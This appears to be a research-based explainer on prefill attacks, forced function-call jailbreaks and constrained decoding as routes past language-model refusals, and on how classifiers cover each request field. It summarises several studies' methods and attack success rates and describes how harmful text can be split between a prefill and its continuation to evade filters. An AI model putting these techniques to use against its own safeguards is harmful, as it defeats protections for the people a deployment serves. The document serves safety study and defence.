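# Harmful content in structured outputs and function-call arguments, and how safety classifiers cover it

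## What a structured request contains and where safety checks apply

Large language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Developers use these models through an application programming interface (API), and a program often reads the reply before any person does. Because programs need text in a predictable format, APIs offer structured output, a model response that must follow a format set by the caller, such as a JSON object with named fields. JSON is a plain-text notation that pairs labels with values inside braces. APIs also offer function calls, structured messages in which the model names a tool and supplies the values to run it with.

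Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and many also run separate filters. These protections are less consistent when harmful text appears in a JSON field or a function-call argument than when it appears in prose, because a format set by the caller can weaken refusals and some filters skip some fields. Understanding these gaps requires knowing what text each part of a request contains and who wrote it.

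### Who writes which part

Suppose a developer builds a weather assistant. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks what the weather is like in Paris, and the model can call a function named `get_weather` that takes a location. Suppose the developer also wants the final reply as a JSON object, so that a phone can display the temperature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* allows both features in one request. The developer's program then sends the model much more than the user's question.

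| Part | Who writes it | In the weather assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer; the API may add to it | An instruction to answer questions about the weather |
| User message | The user | The question about Paris |
| Tool definitions | The developer | The name `get_weather`, its purpose and its one parameter |
| Schema for the reply | The developer | Three fields: city, temperature, summary |
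| Earlier turns | The user and the model; usually the application sends them back | A previous question about Rome and its answer |
| Prefill | The caller, where the API accepts one | The first words of the reply |
| Response text | The model | The finished JSON object |
| Function name | The model, from the developer's list | `get_weather` |
| Arguments | The model | "Paris" |
| Tool result | Whoever runs the function | 25 degrees Celsius |

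The schema and tool definitions both use JSON Schema, a standard way to state which fields a JSON object must have and which values each field may take. An argument is a value that the model writes into a function call, and arguments differ greatly in how much they can hold. In one of OpenAI's examples, a weather function has a `units` argument that allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", so it cannot hold anything harmful, while its `location` argument accepts any string. In another example, a function that sends email has an argument for the message body, which can hold a whole letter. OpenAI also offers custom tools, whose input is free text with no JSON around it, such as a block of Python code.

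A JSON reply and a function call may look alike, but they arrive in different parts of the response. Anthropic's Claude models return a JSON reply in the ordinary text block and a function call in its own block, with the name and arguments as separate entries. A program that reads only the text block therefore misses the function call and its arguments.

Prefill is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's response, which the model then continues. If the caller prefills "The weather in Paris today is", the model's first token comes after "is". The prefilled words appear where the model's own words would, and no separate channel marks them as someone else's. Anthropic does not allow a caller to combine prefill with a JSON reply format.

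Much of this material, including tool descriptions sent in a separate field, ends up as text in the model's prompt. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on" and charges for them as input. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API builds a single system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplied. For a JSON reply, Anthropic adds another system prompt that explains the expected format.

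The table assumes that the developer and the user are different people. A user of the weather app controls only the question, while someone who calls the API directly with their own key controls every request part in the table, including the record of earlier turns. In OpenAI's sample code, the application keeps that record as a list, appends each model output and sends the whole list with the next request, so the model reads the caller's copy. OpenAI and Google also let the caller pass an identifier for the previous response, in which case the provider supplies the record.

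### The function-call cycle

Google's guide *Function calling with the Gemini API* divides a function call into four steps, which are as follows for the Paris question.

1. The developer defines the function by giving its name, its purpose and its parameters.
2. The application sends the definition and the user's question to the model. The model replies with a call in place of prose: the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris".
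3. The application reads the name and the argument and runs the function. It might look up a weather service and get back 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The application sends this result to the model, together with the earlier material, and the model writes the final answer.

OpenAI counts five steps because it leaves out the definition and lists each request and each reply separately. The cycle can repeat, since the model may answer a tool result with another call. A single response may contain several calls or none.

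In step three, software outside the model acts on the message the model has written. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the developer's application executes, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic executes. The developer's code can therefore inspect a client tool's arguments before they take effect, and the provider can do the same for a server tool. Whichever side runs the function also returns the result, but the text in that result may come from elsewhere, such as a web page that neither the developer nor the user has seen.

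By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. The `tool_choice` setting can change this, and the three providers offer much the same options under slightly different names.

| Effect | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses between a call and ordinary text | `auto` | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call at least one function | `required` | `any` | `any` |
| The model must call one particular function | the function's name | `any`, with one function on the allowed list | `tool`, with a name |
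| The model may not call a function | `none` | `none` | `none` |

A forced call is a request under either of the two middle settings, where the model must call a function instead of answering in ordinary text. This is useful to developers whose programs can handle only function calls. Anthropic implements forced calls with a prefill, in which the API writes the opening of the model's message so that it already begins a tool call. As a result, the model writes no explanation before the call, where a plain-text refusal would normally go, even when the prompt asks for one.

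Anthropic's API returns an error if the caller combines forced tool calls with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Claude Mythos Preview does not support forced calls at all, and Anthropic advises developers to leave the tool choice on `auto` and ask for the tool in the prompt.

### Constrained decoding

A model asked for JSON may still drop a bracket or put a sentence before the object, and the program reading the output then fails. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every next token that would break a given schema or grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which compares six such systems on roughly 10,000 real schemas, describes this method as the dominant technique for enforcing structure.

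OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses the example of a schema with a single numeric field called `value`. An opening brace is legal at the start of the reply but illegal once the model has begun writing the field's name. The set of legal tokens changes at every step, so the software has to recompute it each time. To do that quickly, OpenAI converts the schema in advance into a context-free grammar, a set of rules about what may follow what. Such a grammar can describe objects nested to any depth.

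In symbols, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to token x as the next token. Let the mask m(x) be 1 if the grammar allows x at this point and 0 if it does not. The system then samples from

p′(x) = m(x)p(x) / Σ_y m(y)p(y)

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The numerator deletes the illegal tokens. The denominator rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The procedure in Geng and colleagues' paper is a short loop around this formula: update the grammar with the output so far, compute the mask, run the model, apply the mask, draw a token, append it, and stop when the token drawn is the one that marks the end of the text.

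Suppose the model is strongly inclined to decline a request. At the first position, the token that opens a refusal has probability 0.90, an opening brace has 0.06, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.04. The schema requires an object, so the mask is 1 for the brace and 0 for everything else. Dividing by the unmasked total of 0.06 gives the brace a probability of 0.06/0.06 = 1 and the refusal opening 0/0.06 = 0. The strength of the model's original preference doesn't affect this result, and the brace would still end at 1 if it had started at 0.0001.

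When the grammar permits several tokens, the mask preserves their relative odds. Tokenizers often have one token for a bare brace and another for a brace with a quotation mark attached. If these have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 and the grammar permits only these two, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, which is the same three-to-one ratio.

The mask restricts which tokens the model can produce, but it doesn't check their meaning. After the opening brace, the model computes new probabilities for each token in the object. The `summary` field in the weather schema accepts nearly any string, so although the model can't open its response with a refusal, it could still write one there or in any other free-text field.

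Masking invalid tokens one at a time also changes how likely the valid outputs are relative to each other. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, defines the target as the model's original distribution over complete outputs, with invalid outputs set to zero and the rest rescaled. Token masking gives a different distribution because it chooses each token before the later ones exist. Suppose a schema permits only two complete outputs, A and B, and the model gives each one's opening a probability of 0.5. It then gives the required continuation a probability of 0.01 after A's opening and 0.90 after B's. The complete outputs have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.45, so A should appear about 1% of the time. With token masking, A appears half the time, because the schema allows only one continuation after each opening. Masking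 can therefore lead a model to produce text that it would almost never have finished without the constraint.

Commercial services do not necessarily apply the mask as simply as the 0.90 example suggests. OpenAI stated at launch that the model could still refuse an unsafe request under Structured Outputs, and it added a separate `refusal` field so that a program can detect this without parsing prose. Anthropic lets a refusal take precedence over the schema; the response then carries the stop reason "refusal" and may not match the requested format. Its grammar constrains only the final answer, not the model's thinking. The loop in Geng and colleagues' paper makes no provision for refusal. The same is true when a developer runs a downloadable model behind a plain grammar engine, unless the schema itself includes a way to decline, such as an error field.

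Many systems use no mask and rely on training the model to follow a format. OpenAI calls this best-effort function calling, and it remains the default in its older Chat Completions interface, where developers must set `strict` to true to get the guarantee. Without a mask, a refusal that started at 0.90 stays at 0.90, and the model can decline in ordinary words. However, its output follows the format less reliably. On OpenAI's August 2024 test of complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched the schema 93% of the time through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. Geng and colleagues likewise found that a model without constraints had the lowest compliance rate of anything they tested. Developers therefore have a reliability reason to turn the mask on, separate from safety.

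### Refusals and safety classifiers

A refusal is the model's own decision to decline a request. The model learns to refuse in training and generates a refusal as tokens, like any other output, so anything that alters the token probabilities can alter the refusal. A safety classifier is a separate model or service that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful content. An input classifier could read the Paris question before the weather model does, and an output classifier could read the reply before the application receives it. A grammar mask on the main model does not affect the classifier's computation, which is one good reason to use a classifier as well as train the model to refuse.

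The model reads its whole context, which on the services above includes the tool definitions and a description of the format, while a classifier reads only what is passed to it. A classifier's field coverage is the set of request and response fields it reads. With function calls, "input" and "output" describe that set only loosely. A single weather question involves two requests and two responses, and the function's result of 25 degrees is both output from the function and input to the model. A filter on "the user's input and the model's output" might or might not include that result.

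Callers can sometimes see which layer acted. In OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a model's refusal appears in the `refusal` field, while restricted content in the output stops generation with the finish reason `content_filter` and can leave the JSON object incomplete. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a comment in the sample code attributes the `refusal` field to "the OpenAI safety system" while the surrounding text attributes it to the model.

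Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, tried to distinguish the safety layers from outside, using only the replies. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, to OpenAI's gpt-4o as plain prompts. About 94% of the replies were short, fixed refusals, which they attribute to an external filter that replaced the model's text. Another 25 were longer refusals, which they attribute to the model, and six contained harmful content. They classified the refusals by how they looked, but a trained model can also produce a short stock apology, so the 94% is only a reasonable guess at the filter's share. The count of six harmful replies does not depend on that guess.

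### How researchers measure attack success

Six out of 520 is an attack success rate of 1.1%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the model gave harmful content. It usually measures the success of a jailbreak, an input built to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' figure is a baseline because nobody had disguised the requests. It reflects both gpt-4o's own refusals and any filter OpenAI ran at the time. The same test on a downloaded model with no filter would measure only the model's refusals.

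The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and these methods give different results. A phrase search counts every response without an apology as a success, including nonsense. Structured output makes this worse because a model can fill in a schema with empty or irrelevant values, which contain neither an apology nor harm. A judge that reads only the response text makes the opposite error, scoring an empty message as safe when the harmful passage is in a function argument. Small error rates matter a lot when the true rate is low. If a judge mistook one in a hundred of gpt-4o's 514 harmless replies for harmful ones, it would add about five false successes and nearly double the measured success rate.

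The number of tries matters because models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Many testers count a request as broken if any one of k attempts works. If every request had the same independent chance q of success per attempt, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 6/520, that gives 11% after ten attempts and 69% after a hundred. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of equal chances. If the same six requests succeeded every time and the other 514 never did, the rate after a hundred attempts would still be 6/520. Both cases can produce the same single-try rate, so that rate isn't comparable with a best-of-many rate from another paper.

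A model's attack success rate depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Suppose a model answers 2% of flagrant requests and 40% of borderline ones. Its attack success rate is 21% on a set with equal numbers of each, but 5.8% on a set with nine flagrant requests for every borderline one. The set's size also limits the precision of the estimate. Even if the 520 requests were a random sample of all similar requests, six successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.5%.

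## Prefilled responses and the first words of an answer

Prefill gave developers an easy way to control the form of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a developer guide that predates the feature's removal, recommends it for skipping introductions, enforcing JSON or XML and keeping a role-play character consistent. If the caller supplies the opening brace of a JSON object, the model's first token already falls inside the object, so the reply can't open with a sentence such as "Here is the data you asked for". An opening in a character's voice works similarly, because the next sentence is most likely to be in the same voice.

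In an example from Anthropic, the caller starts the response with "Hello, my name is" and the API returns only "Claude. How can I assist you today?" The caller's program has to join the two parts to get a whole sentence.

Prefill matters for safety because a refusal usually comes in the first words of a response, and prefill lets the caller write those words. If the request is x and the caller has supplied k opening tokens, the model draws token k + 1 from p(· | x, first k tokens), the same distribution it would use if it had written the opening itself. An opening that agrees to a harmful request therefore makes the model continue from text it would almost never have written on its own. Whether it then complies depends on how much its safety training changed its behavior beyond the opening.

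### How far safety training reaches into a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few output tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, further trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. They used two small models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

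On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. When the researchers prefilled the base models' answers with short refusals, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

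To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the aligned and base models disagree at each position in a response. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer y, obtained from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. At position k, they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

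D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here π is a model's probability for a token, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is 2.65 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005.

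For both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

The low divergence at later positions could be partly an artifact, since later tokens in a passage are often easy to predict from grammar and context, and two models may agree on them whatever their safety training. Two other results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Additional training raised the divergence at later positions substantially, so there was room for disagreement. The aligned models also continued harmful answers when the researchers prefilled the beginnings.

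Ordinary training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only its opening, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a harmful answer's first token has probability 0.001 and the rest has probability 0.9 given that token, the whole answer has probability 0.0009. The model therefore looks safe in any test that lets it generate its own first token. If a prefill supplies that token instead, the model completes the harmful answer with probability 0.9.

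Qi and colleagues explain that the two usual training methods do little about that second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example responses written by people, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for responses it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for continuing one.

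### Training on responses that begin badly

Qi and colleagues tried to remedy this by supplying the missing examples. Each training example combined a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text is incoherent because it changes course mid-sentence, which is also why such examples rarely occur naturally.

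They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had Meta's safety training, and minimized

α · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term rewards refusing after a harmful start. The second uses harmless instructions x′ with the original model's own answers y′ to keep the model's other behavior from changing. The weight α was 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The safety set contained only 256 examples.

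The researchers then prefilled both versions with the first tokens of the harmful answers. GPT-4 judged the responses on a five-point scale, and only those rated most harmful counted as successes.

| Tokens prefilled | Attack success rate, original Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first column fits the shallow-alignment account well. Prefilling five tokens raised the attack success rate on the original model from near zero to 42.1%, and the next 35 added only about 15 points. Retraining only slightly lowered the model's win rate in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also did better against attacks that use no prefill. On HEx-PHI, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for attacks that add an optimized string of text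 to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that vary the sampling settings.

These results show that a model can learn to recover from a bad opening, but they come from one small model, and the test closely resembled the training. The test prefills were up to 40 tokens long, within the training range of 1 to 100, and the prefills in both training and testing were the beginnings of straightforward harmful answers. An attacker can write other kinds of openings. Qi and colleagues say that future attacks adapted to the method may get past it, and they found that the retrained model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

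*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) pursues the same goal with a staged training schedule, which it tests against standard direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, and the models also resisted prefill attacks better. This suggests that depth depends partly on how a developer organizes training, as well as on whether the data includes explicit recoveries.

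*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead examines the model's internal state. Chat models use special tokens to mark where an assistant's turn begins. The researchers inserted these tokens again partway through harmful responses and examined the model's state at that point. Harmful and harmless responses were easy to tell apart there, and increasingly so as the response grew longer. The state at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. So a model that continues a harmful answer may still contain a usable signal that the answer is harmful, even though it isn't changing the output.

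### Open-weight models in February 2026

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The largest test of prefill attacks on such models is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026), by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 models from six providers, covering the Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7 families. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

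The study used 23 strategies for writing a prefill, with five variants of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. Two safety classifiers then assessed each response. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B scored how far it would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard 8B labeled it harmful or not. An attempt counted as successful only if the first classifier scored the response at least 4 and the second labeled it harmful. Neither classifier received the prefill, so a harmful opening written by the attacker could not count against the model.

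The paper reports two attack success rates, which differ widely. The first covers only the most effective strategy and counts a request as broken if any of that strategy's five variants worked. The second counts a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts worked. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

Success with the best single strategy ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct, but was only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With all 115 attempts, success approached 100% for nearly every model and was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

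How much of this is due to prefill varies by model family. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests under 115 attempts without prefill, so its near-perfect score with prefill mainly reflects refusals that were already weak. Most Llama 3 and 4 models also did badly without prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models had the strongest refusals without prefill, so their results are better evidence that prefill itself causes harmful answers.

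The success rate also depended on the kind of opening. Across six of the recent models, generic agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, agreement that named the subject of the request 47.1%, and the best strategy 73.7%. A test that tries only one simple opening can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

Within most model families, attack success rates were similar at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than parameter count. That may well be right, but they compared sizes on the 115-attempt measure, where success rates are close to 100% for most models, so a moderate advantage for larger models would be hard to see.

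An attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the final answer of a reasoning model. When the researchers prefilled the reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi models, the harmful content from successful attacks typically appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer often contained a refusal. They counted these attacks as successes because the reasoning was well organized and detailed. This is clearly correct for a downloaded model, since the user can read everything. Harmful reasoning would matter less on a service that never returns the raw reasoning.

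GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, resisted prefills in its reasoning. The 120-billion-parameter version gave harmful content for 25% of requests across all attempts. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the figure rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%, but this loss may matter little for harmful requests that need only factual knowledge. An opening tailored to GPT-OSS's own style of reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 4.8 points. A tailored opening also raised success on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, and a further variant reached 83.8%.

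All of these figures come from automated judges. The researchers checked some responses by hand and found a few errors in both directions, but they did not verify whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Most of the requests were general questions, so the results are weaker evidence about technically demanding ones.

### How Anthropic removed prefill

The company that runs a hosted model, by contrast, can change what its API accepts. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.6, announced on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilled assistant messages. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends this restriction to all models from the 4.6 generation on and to Claude Mythos Preview. A request to these models that ends with a partial assistant message now returns a 400 error (invalid request). The release notes repeat the restriction in June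 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic warned in October that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 for the same reason.

The reason Anthropic gives is that models have become better at following instructions, so most uses of prefill no longer need it. It does not mention safety. Its migration advice goes through the old uses one by one:

| Old use of prefill | Replacement |
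|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, or a plain request for the format |
| Choosing one label from a list | A tool with a fixed set of allowed values, or structured outputs |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Continuing an interrupted response | A user message that quotes the last words and asks for the rest |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn |
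| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |

The last row shows that developers were already using prefill to weaken refusals for legitimate purposes. The model cannot limit that effect to harmless requests, so removing prefill closes an attack route whatever the caller's motive. Callers can still determine parts of the output by other means, such as a schema that forces text into the response. Some newer Claude models also reject forced calls.

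The restriction applies only to the last message. Callers can still put invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, but a user message then follows, so the model begins a new turn and chooses its own first token. The new turn also places a turn marker after the invented text, and *Any-Depth Alignment* found the clearest signal of harm at that marker in other models. It is unknown whether Claude benefits in the same way.

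Resistance to bad openings still has some value on a model that rejects prefill, and Anthropic continued to test for it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of the Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic's report on the model's testing), notes that the company seeded conversations about self-harm with harmful prefills and that the model corrected course 96% of the time. That figure covers only self-harm and isn't comparable with the rates for weapons requests above.

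### Where an API change does not reach

Older Claude models still accept prefill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire from Anthropic's API on November 30, 2026, but Anthropic still lists Haiku 4.5 among its current models. Newer Claude models may also reject prefill when accessed outside Anthropic's API. In June 2026, in the thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on Google's developer forum, a user posted an Opus 4.6 error that read "the conversation must end with a user message". It is less clear which other companies' models accept prefill. Struppek and colleagues write that several providers' APIs support it, but do not name them. A developer who relies on prefill being unavailable should test each model and host separately.

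No API change can protect an open-weight model on someone else's computer. An API can reject a request because it sits between the caller and the model, but a person who runs the weights locally assembles the whole token sequence, including the turn markers and the first words of the answer. They can also switch off any filter supplied with the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse prefills and run filters for its own customers, but this doesn't affect other copies.

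The developer of an open-weight model can still change the weights before release, for example through recovery training, which makes simple prefills less effective. But the user can then change the weights again. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. The model's predictions again changed most for the first few tokens. When training kept the predictions for those tokens close to the original model's, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this constraint, but a person training a downloaded model can leave it out.

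Users can also remove refusals by editing the model's weights directly, a technique called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues found that edited versions of three models answered 78.2% to 98.3% of the ClearHarm requests without prefill, roughly the rate that all their prefill strategies combined achieved on the original models. Even a perfect defense against prefill would therefore leave other ways to misuse the same model. Prefill is still the easiest method, because it needs no training and little code.

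### Reading the prefill and the continuation together

On a hosted service that accepts prefill, a safety classifier can catch what the model fails to refuse, provided it checks the right text. The prefill arrives in the request, and the service returns the continuation in the response. A filter that checks only user messages and newly generated text therefore misses the prefill. A filter that checks both the prefill and the continuation may still check them separately.

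As a harmless example, suppose a filter is meant to stop a company's assistant from revealing door codes. The caller prefills "The code for the server room is" and the model continues with "4417". The leak is recognizable only when the two parts are read together, because the prefill contains no code and the continuation is just a number. Harmful instructions can be split in the same way, with the subject named in the prefill and the steps in the continuation, and the split can even fall inside a word.

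The classifier should read the original request, followed by the prefill and the continuation as one response. If the service streams its output, the joined text has to include the prefill from the first check, because the earliest new words depend on it most. If the user can see the model's reasoning, the joined text should include that too. Otherwise the classifier could see only a polite final refusal and approve a response that had already given a complete harmful answer.

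If a caller prefills something harmful and the model declines to continue, a classifier that reads the whole response could flag the model for the caller's words. Struppek and colleagues hid the prefill from their judges to avoid this error, which made sense because they wanted to measure what the models had added. A deployed filter, however, has to decide whether the combined text is safe to deliver. If the service records where the caller's text ended, the filter can block the combined response and the log can still show who wrote each part.

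## Harmful text in function-call arguments

Several Claude models that reject a prefilled response still let a caller force a function call. The response then begins inside the call, and what the model writes next becomes an argument.

### Why an argument can hold a whole answer

An argument that accepts any string can run to several pages, because the model writes it the same way it writes prose. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary programming with the way models fill in arguments. A Python program that calls a function without a required value normally stops with an error. If a user asks a model to schedule a meeting and doesn't mention a time, the model may fill in 09:00, because the schema requires a time. A required parameter therefore pushes the model to produce text, and the caller's description of the function specifies what that text should contain.

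The function doesn't have to exist, since nothing runs until the caller's program acts on the call. Developers use this for harmless purposes. For example, Anthropic's documentation suggested defining a tool, such as `record_summary`, just to get JSON in a chosen format. The program reads the summary from the arguments without running a function. A caller who wants harmful instructions can read them from the arguments in the same way.

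Harmful text in a function-call argument is a different problem from an agent taking a harmful action. If an assistant deletes the wrong customer account, the call contains only an account number, so a classifier looking for harmful text would find nothing. Protection has to come from permissions or a confirmation step. If an argument contains instructions for making a weapon, permissions don't help, because the harm comes from someone reading the text, whether or not the tool runs. A call can have both problems, as when an assistant emails someone a threat. Liu and colleagues count only harmful text, because misusing a real tool also requires permission to run it and a way around the application's own checks.

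To exploit arguments in this way, an attacker usually has to write the function definition, which requires direct access to the API or to a product that accepts custom functions. Liu and colleagues exclude services where the developer fixes the functions on the server. However, a user of such a service, such as an email assistant, can still ask for a harmful message, and the model then puts its answer in an argument without any special technique by the user.

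### Early tests on GPT-4

Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4's function calling in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023). According to *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), Pelrine's team designed three functions to get around the model's safety training, and all three failed. Wu and colleagues say the functions failed because the team supplied the harmful request as an argument and looked for the answer in the model's final reply. They argue that the weakness lies earlier in the function-calling process, when the model writes the arguments.

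That explanation is plausible, but where the earlier team looked can't be the only reason. Wu and colleagues later got GPT-4o to repeat a harmful argument in its final reply for 96% of their requests. Harmful text can therefore reach the final reply once the model has written it as an argument. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2023 functions never required the model to write harmful text as an argument.

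An informal online post, *Jailbreaking GPT-4 with the tool API*, did examine the arguments. Its writers forced gpt-4-0125-preview, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, to call functions they had invented. The model wrote racist stereotypes and advice on violent crime into the arguments. It did not produce this content when the writers removed the tools and moved the instructions for these examples into the system prompt.

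The results were uneven. The writers could not get racial slurs or bomb-making guides, and for some other requests the system prompt alone was enough to get harmful text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, mostly complied without any tool. One reader said several of the stereotypes were mild. The post gives no success rates and presents its results only as proof that the problem exists. The writers thought GPT-4's safe behavior in chat had not carried over to a new interface, and Wu and colleagues tested much the same idea a few months later.

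### The 2024 study of six models

Wu and colleagues' paper at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference, is the founding study of this problem. They used a 50-request subset of AdvBench because the full set contains many near-duplicates. Their attack forces the model to call a function whose required argument is the harmful text, under an innocent pretext. GPT-4-1106-preview, one of the six models tested, also judged whether each response was harmful.

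For each request, the researchers tried up to five slightly different versions of the function and stopped at the first success.

| Model | Attack success rate, one try | Up to five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% |

The average attack success rate is 85% with one try and 97% with five. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant, at 58% with one try and 86% with five. If every request had the same independent 58% chance of succeeding on each try, five tries would break about 99% of them. Instead, seven of the 50 requests failed all five times, which suggests that Gemini refused some subjects much more firmly than others.

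For comparison, the researchers ran three existing chat attacks that disguise a harmful request as a programming task. The best of these reached only 52% on Claude 3 Sonnet and 46% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But on GPT-4o, two of them reached 90% and 92%, better than the function attack's 80% on one try, and one matched the function attack's 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because some chat attacks also worked on these models, a high success rate through function calls doesn't by itself show that function calls are the weak point. Showing that would require running the same attack with and without them.

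### What made the attack work

Wu and colleagues ran two such comparisons on three of the models. In one, they sent the text of the function definition as an ordinary chat message. In the other, they kept the function definition but changed the setting from a forced call to `auto`, which let the model choose whether to call the function.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
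|---|---|---|---|
| Forced call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Optional call | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| Same text as a chat message | 12% | 0% | 4% |

The researchers interpret the chat result as evidence that safety training covers function calls less well than chat. But moving the text into chat put the instructions in the user's message instead of a function definition, and also removed the requirement to make a call. The optional-call test helps separate these two changes because it kept the function definition and only made the call optional.

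On GPT-4o, forcing the function call accounts for almost the whole effect. When the call was optional, the attack worked on one request out of 50, compared with six out of 50 in chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results give no evidence that function definitions alone made GPT-4o more likely to comply.

By contrast, when the function call was optional, the attack worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for about a third of requests, although the same text almost never worked in chat. Presenting the request as a function therefore made these models more compliant even without forcing the call. Forcing it raised the success rate by another 64 percentage points for Claude and 54 for Gemini.

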